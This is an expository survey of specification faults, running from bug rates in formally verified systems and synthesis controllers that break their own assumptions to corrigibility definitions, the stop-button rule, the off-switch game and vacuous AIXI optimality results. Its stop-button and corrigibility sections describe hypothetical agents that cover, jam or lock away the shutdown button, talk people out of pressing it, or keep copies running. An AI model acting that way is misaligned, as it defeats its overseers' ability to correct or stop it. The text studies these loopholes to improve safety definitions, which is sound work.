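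Goldweber and colleagues had decided against changing code. They argued that specifications are shorter and that a tool can automatically discard useless changes to them by checking which of two versions is stricter. They expected changes to code to cause many more false alarms. Amaral and colleagues' results fit that prediction, since more than half of the surviving changes they checked had no effect, though the two teams worked on very different programs.

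However, changing code can find faults that changing the specification misses. One of the five weak specifications was meant to describe the common elements of two lists, but the empty list always satisfies it. MutDafny exposes this weakness by deleting the lines that add elements to the result. The program then always returns an empty list and still passes verification.

Suppose IronSpec changed that specification from "if x is in the result, x is in both lists" to "x is in the result exactly when it is in both lists". The original program meets this stricter version, but Amaral and colleagues note that Dafny needs an extra loop invariant (a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop) to prove it. The existing proof lacks that invariant, so IronSpec would discard the change at the last filter. Its sanity checker would not raise a flag either, because the postcondition mentions both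 inputs and the output.

### What a bug rate measures

The studies support at least three different rates:

| Study | Specification bugs | Share of all bugs counted | Systems or programs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICTA, seL4 | about 150, before completion | about 33% of 460 | 1 of 1 |
| Compiler tests, CompCert | 2 | 18% of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 12.5% of 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Goldweber and colleagues | 10 | counted only specification bugs | 6 of 6 |
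| Amaral and colleagues | 5 | counted only specification bugs | 5 of 24 |

The number of bugs per system depends on how researchers divide them up. Goldweber and colleagues report an average of 1.7 bugs per system, but they count the AWS faults in Encrypt and Decrypt separately even though the two have the same causes. Counting bugs per line of code avoids this problem, but there is little reason to expect the number of faults to grow in proportion to length, because a large system contains many lines of internal proof and users have to trust only a small part of its specification. Amaral and colleagues report one weak specification for every 241 lines, in files that average about 50 lines. At that rate, QBFT's 15,071 lines of program and proof would contain more than 60 specification bugs, but the testers found three.

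The proportion of bugs that are specification bugs depends on what else the researchers counted. If Fonseca and colleagues had left out the unverified connecting code, their two specification bugs would have made up 40% of the total instead of 12.5%. A low proportion can mean that the rest of the system has many bugs.

The share of systems with specification bugs is the most useful rate for someone deciding whether to trust a verified system, but it is also the rate most affected by how researchers choose their sample. The IronSpec study did not choose its six systems at random. All use Dafny and have public code, and three are Ethereum projects from one company, Consensys, whose engineers may have similar habits. Even in a random sample, finding bugs in all six systems would be compatible with a true share as low as 54%, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval.

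Amaral and colleagues chose their 24 files at random, so the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 24, about 7% to 42%, applies to the collection they drew from. That collection consists mostly of a public benchmark and includes beginners' exercises. The IBM group's figure of 20% is the share of hardware specifications that passed vacuously on early runs, which is a different measure.

Undetected bugs make all of these counts too low. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many they missed, and no tool reports a requirement that neither the developers nor the testers thought of. Including disputed bugs, however, raises the counts. Together, Fonseca's and Goldweber's teams found specification faults in eight of nine systems. The total falls to six of nine without the findings for IronFleet, whose developers rejected the finding, and Chapar, where the fault was in an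 example program.

These figures count faults in specifications, not failures of the systems. In most of the cases the researchers describe in detail, the program was correct, but the specification would also have allowed a worse one. Notional Finance is the only case here in which a specification fault let a known vulnerability into a system that people were using, and it was discovered outside these surveys. The figures also do not measure how often formal definitions of AI safety are faulty, because none of the samples included such definitions.

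The evidence justifies checking the specification of any verified system before relying on the system, even if experts wrote the specification. Goldweber and colleagues started with no knowledge of daisy-nfsd's code and found the fault in only one or two hours.

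## 2010 to 2025: rules a system can satisfy by preventing their trigger

In most of the surveyed systems, the program was better than its specification required because the programmers knew what it was for. Reactive synthesis removes that protection because a tool generates the system, typically a controller that has to keep responding to inputs, to satisfy the specification. If the specification permits absurd behavior, the tool may well produce it.

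Specifications for synthesis usually have the form

Ass → Gua

where Ass is a set of assumptions about the environment and Gua is what the system guarantees in return. The implication is true whenever Ass is false. As Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, point out, a system can therefore satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. They compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured, and who then injures one himself in the last few minutes.

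Their formal example concerns requests (r) and grants (g):

(G F r and G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Here "¬r W g" means that there is no request until a grant comes, even if a grant never comes. The specification assumes that the environment keeps making requests forever, but waits for a grant after each request before making another. Under that assumption, the system should grant each request one step later. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment has to wait for a grant that never comes, so it cannot keep making requests. The assumption is then false, which makes the implication true.

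Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce systems that satisfy their specifications by making the assumptions fail. In their example, two robots share a small maze with a narrow middle passage. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. A tool called slugs generated a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has gone up through the passage, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

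### Assumptions that a system can break

The vacuity test would flag the circuit that never grants anything. The circuit's assumption is false on every run, so the circuit still passes when "g" in the guarantee is replaced with "false". That test needs a finished system, but engineers can find the fault earlier by checking the assumptions alone.

Tel Aviv University's manual for Spectra, a specification language for synthesis, defines a well-separated environment as one that no system can force to violate its assumptions from any reachable state. Bloem and colleagues cite Klein and Pnueli's *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010) for the problem of systems that can force such violations. GR(1) is a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is comparatively fast.

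The Spectra manual gives an example about a vehicle that carries cargo between stations. Two of its assumptions are:

- The vehicle is at a station again and again, forever.
- If the motor is stopped, then at the next step the vehicle is at a station only if it is at one now, and vice versa.

Each assumption is reasonable, but a controller can stop the motor between stations and leave it off. The vehicle then never reaches a station, which violates the first assumption. The tool reports the two assumptions as a core, a minimal set that causes the problem. An engineer could weaken the first one to "the vehicle keeps reaching a station or stopping", which the controller cannot violate by stopping the motor.

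That repair would not be enough. The manual notes that there are several ways to force a violation, and two of the other assumptions allow one of them. One requires the cargo sensor to read "true" at the step after the controller drops cargo, and the other requires it to read "false" at the step after the controller drives backwards. If the controller does both at once, no reading can satisfy both assumptions, so the environment has to violate one.

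Maoz and Ringert checked 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016) and concluded that lack of well-separation was a common problem. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann had already connected this problem to vacuity in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008). They noted that a system that can falsify a specification's assumption can satisfy the specification vacuously, and they accepted an assumption only if some environment could satisfy it whatever the system did.

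### Remedies

Bloem and colleagues set out four goals for a synthesized system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they don't, keep trying when success depends on luck, and let the environment satisfy the assumptions where possible. A specification that says only that the assumptions imply the guarantees ensures just the first goal.

One remedy is to read the implication more strictly, so that the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee (one that a finite run can violate) before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This rules out the circuit that never grants anything, because that circuit breaks its guarantee one step after the first request. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, the circuit doesn't break it at any particular step, so it passes again.

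Engineers can also swap the roles and check that the environment could fulfil its assumptions whatever the system does, a condition that Bloem and colleagues call rather strong. The maze fails it because one robot can always block the other by parking in the passage, even though a sensible strategy exists in which they take turns. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, including the plain implication, and found that none met all four goals.

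Majumdar and colleagues later constrained the generated system rather than the assumptions. At every point in a run, the system must leave the environment some way to fulfil its assumptions. For a single recurring goal, this requirement is the formula AG EF goal, which says that the goal can still be reached from every reachable state. No condition on individual traces is equivalent to it. In the worst case, their algorithm's running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In the maze, it produces the strategy of taking turns.

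### The stop-button rule under test

The stop-button rule G(press → F off) has the same weakness if an agent can influence whether anyone presses the button, though the synthesis papers do not discuss stop buttons. An engineer who models "press" as a free input, as is usual for a hardware request line, assumes that the agent has no such influence.

Consider five agents. People can press the button at any time, even when the agent is off, unless the agent prevents it.

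- The obedient agent works until someone presses the button, then stops for good.
- The blocker covers the button before anyone can reach it and works forever.
- The idle agent is off from the start.
- The late blocker behaves like the obedient agent for a minute. If nobody has pressed the button by then, it covers the button permanently.
- The jammer lets about one attempt in a thousand through, and stops for good when one succeeds.

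All five satisfy the rule. As before, the vacuity test replaces "off" to get G ¬press and replaces "press" to get G F off. The pass is vacuous if either formula holds.

| Agent | G(press → F off) | G ¬press | G F off | AG EF press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Blocker | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Idle | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Late blocker | holds | fails | fails | fails |
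| Jammer | holds | fails | fails | holds |

The first substitution detects the blocker and the second detects the idle agent, but neither detects the late blocker. Someone might press its button in the first minute, so G ¬press is false. If nobody does, the agent works forever, so G F off is also false. One press on one possible run is enough to make the pass non-vacuous.

Adding AG EF press, the requirement that a press always remains possible, rules out the late blocker, because no press is possible after the first minute. It doesn't rule out the jammer. At each step, both the jammer and the obedient agent can either go on working or receive a press and stop, so their state graphs are identical. The truth of a temporal formula depends only on the graph, so no formula about "press" and "off" can distinguish the two agents.

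To tell them apart, the model needs either probabilities or a new signal, "try", for attempts to press the button. An engineer could then require G(try → F off), which the jammer violates. But the agent might lock the door to the room with the button so that nobody tries to press it, which satisfies the new rule by preventing its trigger, just as jamming satisfied the old one.

AG EF press also leaves other loopholes. An agent can satisfy the formula while talking people out of pressing the button, since they still could press it. It can delay every press for a year. It can press the button itself, because "press" does not specify who pressed the button. If the model leaves the agent's own choices open, the agent can even keep the button covered, as long as it could choose to uncover it.

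The property can also be too strong. In the three-state model used earlier to measure coverage, nobody can press the button once the agent has stopped. AG EF press is therefore false even for the obedient agent, so the engineer has to write AG(off or EF press) instead.

The second half of the original rule is also weak. "F off" sets no deadline, and an agent that turns itself back on one step later still complies. If "off" describes only the original machine, copies of the agent elsewhere can keep running.

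### Five desiderata

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues were sceptical of closing such loopholes one at a time, with one penalty for deception, another for blocking the button, and so on. An agent that still gained from deceiving people would have a reason to look for methods that the penalties did not cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent without that incentive. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it.

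They studied agents that maximize expected utility, a numerical score for outcomes, and asked for a utility function U with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or cause anyone else to.
4. It has no incentive to build other agents unless they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes its normal utility function, U_N.

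The first desideratum is essentially the stop-button rule, and the others address the loopholes. The second excludes agents that choose to block the button, the third excludes agents that press it themselves, the fourth excludes agents that leave disobedient machines running, and the fifth excludes the idle agent. The second and third concern incentives, which a list of possible runs doesn't show. An agent that would gain by blocking the button but can't reach it has the same possible runs as an agent with no incentive to block it.

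In the model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. The first action can change the probability of a press, so the model can represent the agent blocking a press, which the hardware engineer's free input cannot.

The obvious way to build U is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward is too low or too high. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 unit of normal utility, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the model gives the following expected utilities:

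| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward is 10. But if the agent might win a lottery or suffer a loss, the value of normal operation changes and a fixed reward no longer matches that value.

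### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, called utility indifference. It adjusts the reward to whatever the agent has done. Let U_S be a utility function that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button after the first action a, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

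The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press. The second cancels the utility it expects from U_S. The expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent will not give up any U_N merely to change the probability of a press.

This version meets the first desideratum. Once someone presses the button, f(a) is a constant, so the agent chooses its last action by U_S alone and shuts down. The version also meets the fifth in a sense, because until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that believes nobody will press it.

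That belief makes it violate the third desideratum. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. "No press" would then imply heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates the second desideratum.

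The theorem about costs is still true. It covers manipulative actions that lower the expected value of U_N given no press, but building the arm raises that value from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formal condition was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The condition was too weak as a specification of "no manipulation", since it missed the case in the coin example.

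The agent also fails the fourth desideratum. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown command would take a little extra effort. The agent won't make that effort, however low the U_S score for machines that keep running, because f(a) compensates it for the loss.

The fault here lies partly in the desiderata. Read strictly, the fourth and fifth conflict whenever keeping other machines obedient takes resources, because an agent that must act exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button can't use any for that purpose. Soares and colleagues noticed this conflict and asked how much an agent should use. Setting no limit would also be wrong, because the agent might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They also left open what shutting down means for an agent halfway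 through constructing a building, and concluded that no solution to the problem yet existed.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, instead models a robot that is uncertain what a human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a rule about switches.

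If the human decides wrongly 45% of the time, however, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the robot does better by acting. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, cites a result by Garber and colleagues that when neither player sees everything, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait.

In 2018 Ryan Carey published counterexamples that drop another assumption, that the programmers have correctly described the robot's uncertainty. If every utility function the robot considers possible rates an action at 10, the robot learns nothing about the action from an order to stop, and will conclude that the human is mistaken. Soares and colleagues had described a similar case in 2015, in which an agent is supposed to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. The agent is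 willing to learn which, but will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

In specification terms, the off-switch theorem states a sound property over too narrow a set of environments. It covers only robots whose designers included the correct objective among those the robot considers possible, but a stop button is most useful when that objective is missing.

### Shutdown instructability

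Carey and Everitt's 2023 definition, shutdown instructability, makes the human's part explicit. As Nayebi restates it for the off-switch game, it has three clauses:

- Obedience: if the human says "off", the system shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human says "off" whenever, on the information available, the action is worse for the human than shutdown.
- Caution: shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least zero.

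Carey and Everitt proved that together these guarantee the human an expected benefit of at least zero. In the one-round game, the system shuts down if the human says "off". If the human doesn't, then by Vigilance the action was at least as good as shutdown. Either way, the result is at least as good as shutting down immediately, which by Caution is worth at least zero. The converse is false because a disobedient system can also be beneficial.

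Unlike the stop-button rule, Vigilance requires the trigger to occur when it should. A blocker can satisfy Obedience by preventing anyone from giving the order, but Vigilance then fails. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, so it does not protect the user. If an engineer assumes Vigilance as a fact about people, the proof will not show whether the agent lets them be vigilant. The idle agent satisfies all three clauses, which is acceptable for a definition meant to prevent harm.

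### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi describes his framework as the first implementable one for corrigibility. It replaces the single utility function with a weighted sum of five, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching off unasked.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the estimated chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message the assistant sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
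4. Caution: a penalty for changing what the assistant could still achieve on a range of other goals.
5. Usefulness at the task, which never exceeds a bound B.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game. If the weights are far enough apart, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and it maximizes usefulness within those limits. The first utility rules out both the blocker and the idle agent. The third still allows an assistant to choose true statements that mislead.

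A vacuity check on the published definitions reveals a problem with the second utility. Nayebi defines the "agent-off" states as all states that follow either the assistant switching itself off or the human answering "off". He then defines the switch as working if the human's "off" leads to an agent-off state. The first definition guarantees that it does. Even if the switch is broken and the assistant carries on after the human says "off", the resulting state counts as agent-off because it followed that answer.

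Every switch therefore works by definition, the penalty is always zero, and deleting the second utility would change nothing. The Obedience clause in Nayebi's restatement has the same defect. The three conditions on the gaps between the weights also use every weight except the second, which is the kind of clue Gerhart and Yelowitz looked for. An engineer could repair the definition by describing "off" independently, for example as a state in which the assistant takes no further action. The claim that the best policy leaves the switch alone would then need a separate proof.

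For games with many rounds, Nayebi defines corrigibility by four conditions:

- C1: if either party chooses "off", the system shuts down.
- C2: the assistant never disables, hides or presses the switch, and never reduces human control more than doing nothing would.
- C3: every agent it creates meets the same conditions.
- C4: within these limits, it pursues its task.

Choosing "off" ends play under the rules of the game, so every assistant satisfies C1. But the human can answer only when the assistant asks for approval, so if it never asks, the human can never choose "off". This is the stop-button fault again. C2 has to exclude such an assistant, and whether it does depends on what counts as disabling the switch.

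The main theorem for many rounds bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its utilities imperfectly. It relies on a discount factor γ, which sets how much each round counts compared with the one before. The theorem assumes that three safety margins all exceed

2 B_max γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the four largest weights plus B times the smallest. The third margin is less than the fourth weight, and B_max is more than four times the fourth weight. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because B_max grows with them. In reinforcement learning, γ is usually above 0.9. The theorem covers only assistants that care very little about the next round, which are the ones least likely to plan around a stop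 button.

The same theorem guarantees a net benefit to the human if g, the lowest expected usefulness in any safe situation, is at least B. But usefulness can't exceed B, so g must equal B, and the formula then gives a permitted error of zero. The guarantee therefore applies only to an assistant that has made no errors and is always as useful as possible. Nayebi's one-round version is better because it permits some error whenever g is positive.

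Nayebi does not state these consequences in the main text. They follow from the printed definitions by simple algebra, and checking whether the premises can hold for realistic values would have revealed them.

The treatment of learning errors also has a scope problem. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average over cases, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible history. A learned utility can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, which may include someone pressing a stop button.

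Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible. He shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The late blocker would pass such a check if the check covered less than the first minute.

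## 2015 to 2025: definitions that every agent satisfies, or none

Nayebi's many-round theorem covers only assistants that give very little weight to the next round. Other definitions in the theory of AI agents have a simpler fault: either every agent satisfies them or no agent can. Theorists found these faults by proof, often in a few lines. The checks that engineers use on software specifications could also have exposed most of them.

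### AIXI and Pareto optimality

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

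AIXI is an agent designed to act in an unknown environment. It assigns a positive weight to every computable environment, with more weight for those that a short program can describe, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value.

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI qualifies because it has the highest weighted average performance across the class, and a policy that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher average.

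*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites this theorem as a merit of AIXI, even though no computer can run AIXI. The book adds that other agents do better in our environment because they start with knowledge of it, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

A year later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and always presses A, while a rival presses A twice and then switches to B. One environment where the rival does worse is enough to show that it is not at least as good everywhere. One such environment gives no reward for the first two steps. If the third press is A, it gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step, and if the third press is B, it gives 0 forever. If the steps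 are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent that always presses A gets 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4, and the rival gets 0.

The same construction works for any policy and any rival that does better in some environment. To do better, the rival must choose a different action after some finite number of steps. Leike and Hutter define a "buddy environment" that replays the observations and rewards up to that point, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. A program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. Therefore, no rival that does better than a policy in one environment can do at least as well in all the others.

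Whether the definition is vacuous depends on the class of environments. If the class contains a single environment, where A always gives a reward and B never does, only the policy that keeps pressing A is Pareto optimal. But restricting the class to finite-state problems does not stop the definition from being vacuous, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many states.

Hutter's theorem is still true, but it is no longer a reason to prefer AIXI, because it holds equally for the agent that always presses A. AIXI also has the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because that measure is the same weighted average that AIXI maximizes. This score does distinguish between policies, but its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and nobody has found a natural choice of language.

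To show how much this matters, Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" (a prior is the set of weights an agent starts with). For any computable policy π, they define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. If this environment gets ten times as much weight as all the usual ones together, an agent that departs from π expects a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because ten-elevenths of the weight is on being punished. It will therefore stick to π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, and won't discover that the punishment isn't real.

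With such a prior, AIXI can do worse than random guessing at predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. If the policy π gets only every third prediction right, AIXI will follow π and be right a third of the time. If the intelligence measure uses a prior like this, an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result for AIXI remained that was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of weights. Their review of the proposed standards includes some that are too easy and some that are too hard:

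| Standard | What it requires | Which policies meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | the highest possible value there | ones chosen with knowledge of the environment |
| Pareto optimality | no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | all |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | the highest weighted average | depends on the weights |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | in every environment, the shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero | none |
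| Weak asymptotic optimality | in every environment, the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero | an agent called BayesExp, but not AIXI |

They were not satisfied with weak asymptotic optimality either, because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its present position. An agent can therefore meet the standard by walking into a trap where every action earns nothing, since its shortfall is zero from then on. Like the robot in the maze that met its specification by making the assumptions false, the agent changes its surroundings so that the requirement becomes easy to meet.

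Thirteen years after Hutter's theorem, a paper he co-wrote proved that it was trivial. The absurd program test, which Gerhart and Yelowitz had proposed in the 1970s, would have found the problem. "Always press A" is about the shortest possible policy, and anyone trying to prove that it was not Pareto optimal would soon have found the buddy environment. Checking for unused assumptions would not have found the problem, because the proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does use the fact that AIXI maximizes something, even though the conclusion holds for every other policy too.

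### Every agent maximizes something

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI begin with theorems about consistent choice. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Some writers concluded from such theorems that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals, and would therefore resist shutdown and gather resources.

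In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that "maximizes some utility function" does not exclude any behaviour. For any policy π, we can define a utility function on complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, and no policy can get more, so π maximizes expected utility in every environment. The obedient agent from the stop-button example maximizes one function of this kind, and the blocker maximizes another. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature's utility function returns 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation. AI Impacts notes that others had made the observation before Shah.

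A utility function that gives every history the same score would also prove the point, since every policy maximizes it. Shah's function is more instructive because it would still work if the definition required π to score higher than policies that behave differently.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah as arguing that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment calls this argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts likewise argues that consistency pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, even if it doesn't guarantee it.

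One way to restore some content to the definition is to restrict the utility functions it allows. Suppose a trader will pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. A trader who starts with an apple can make all three swaps and end up with the same apple and three cents less. If utility depends only on what the trader finally owns, and more money is better, no utility function explains this behaviour. Each swap would have to raise utility, so an apple and three cents less would have to be better than an apple alone. If utility can depend on the whole history, a utility function that ranks trading in circles above keeping the apple can explain the same behaviour.

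Restricting utility functions to final outcomes would make the definition too strong, because such a function can't represent a person who wants to keep a promise and so cares about how an outcome came about as well as what it is. The definition would also still be too weak in one respect, because a constant function trivially meets the restriction and every policy maximizes it.

Defenders of the original argument reply that training will eliminate preferences for going in circles. Developers reward AI systems for results, so a system that wasted its money on circular trades would score badly and training would change it. This is reasonable, but it adds a premise about training that the theorem does not contain. Shah accepts that reward-based training can be a reason to expect goal-directed systems. He objected to deriving that conclusion from consistency alone.

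The fault could be found from the definition alone. In software terms it is a case of inherent vacuity, which Fisman and colleagues had studied in 2008 for temporal logic. Their tools could not have handled a definition about utility functions, but asking whether any agent fails the condition would have exposed the fault. Rushby's method also exposes it, because "Some policy does not maximize any utility function" is a natural putative theorem, and the attempt to prove it fails at once.

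### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Another repair is to replace the yes-or-no definition with a measure. Vanessa Kosoy, who was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when she appeared on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), proposed one based on complexity. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a suitable prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

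C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here C is a measure of complexity, roughly the length of the shortest description in bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a fixed reference prior. The condition requires every policy that achieves the goal as well as π does to be much more complex than the goal itself.

Suppose a goal takes 2,000 bits to describe, the agent uses the reference prior, and no policy shorter than 50,000 bits does as well as π. Then g is 48,000. Shah's utility function scores about zero, because describing it means describing π. If the twitching creature's movements take 5,000 bits to describe, its utility function also takes about 5,000 bits. π′ can be the creature's own policy, which is about the same length, so g is again about zero.

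The dogmatic prior is a harder test of this formula. Suppose a creature twitches in a pattern that takes 50,000 bits to describe. Let ζ put three-quarters of its weight on an environment that rewards the creature for following the pattern and gives nothing after the first departure, and spread the remaining quarter as ζ₀ does. Let U be the sum of the rewards, which might take 100 bits to describe. Any policy that departs from the pattern loses more than it could gain, so a policy that does as well as the creature's must reproduce all 50,000 bits. But ζ gives every environment at least a quarter of the weight that ζ₀ does, so D is at most 2 bits. The formula then gives a g of nearly 49,900 for twitching.

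Kosoy intended the D term to prevent dogmatic priors, and it does exclude priors that give no weight to some environments. But it adds almost no penalty for a threat, however complicated. So "suitable" would have to be defined to exclude the prior in this example, or the formula would have to penalize the length of the prior's description. The second change works because any description of the threat must include a description of the twitching pattern.

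A later measure avoids the problem by fixing the prior and the goal in advance. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent as

g = −log Pr[a random policy has a loss no greater than the agent's]

where loss is the opposite of utility and the random policy comes from a fixed distribution. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has a g of 10 bits. This measures how well an agent does at a stated goal, so someone who wants to discover an agent's goal still has to subtract the complexity of each candidate.

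Other researchers have also asked to what extent, rather than whether, a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues for estimating the probability that a system is an "agent" or "just a device". The method's prior favours simple utility functions, which again counts against a utility function made to fit a single policy. The paper also develops its own measure for arbitrary variables in a causal model.

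### Two doors

A definition can also demand so much that no agent satisfies it. In learning theory, an agent's regret in an environment is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that environment would get. Someone who wanted a learning agent to be reliable might require low regret in every environment.

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors at the first step and can never go back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the doors are reversed. The agent sees the same thing in both environments before it chooses.

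| Policy | Regret if the left door is good | Regret if the right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go left with probability p | 1 − p | p |

The two regrets always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no information to reason from, and more time doesn't help, because the first choice is final. Each environment alone has a perfect policy, so the definition fails only because it requires one policy to do well in both.

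Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind, in which the first action leads to "heaven" or "hell". The example also shows why regret and asymptotic optimality have opposite faults. Regret counts all the reward lost by going through the wrong door, so no policy can keep it low in both environments. Asymptotic optimality ignores that loss, because an agent behind the wrong door is doing as well as any agent can there.

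An engineer could have found this fault with the oldest consistency check, which is to look for something that satisfies all the requirements. Here the search fails after a few lines of arithmetic. Reactive synthesis tools automate a similar check when they report that no system can meet a specification.

One remedy is to exclude traps from the class of environments. Leike and Hutter mention that a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent reaches strong asymptotic optimality in one such class, where the agent can always get back to every state. The theorem is correct, but it leaves out irreversible mistakes, which are a large part of what people worry about with powerful AI. It has the same scope fault as a binary-search specification that excludes lists with repeats.

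Another option is to require low regret on average, according to a prior. If the agent gives 99% of the weight to the environment where the left door is good, going left has an average regret of 0.01. But which actions meet the requirement then depends on the prior, and an agent with the weights reversed can meet it by going right.

Kosoy's fix, published in 2019 as delegative reinforcement learning, gives the agent more information by letting it delegate decisions to an advisor, typically a human. The advisor never walks into a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but may otherwise be much less skilled than the agent. At the two doors, the agent delegates and the advisor takes whichever door is good, so the regret is zero in both environments. The agent then resumes making its own decisions wherever it has established that an action is safe. Kosoy proved that,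 for problems with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, such an agent can achieve low regret while delegating only occasionally.

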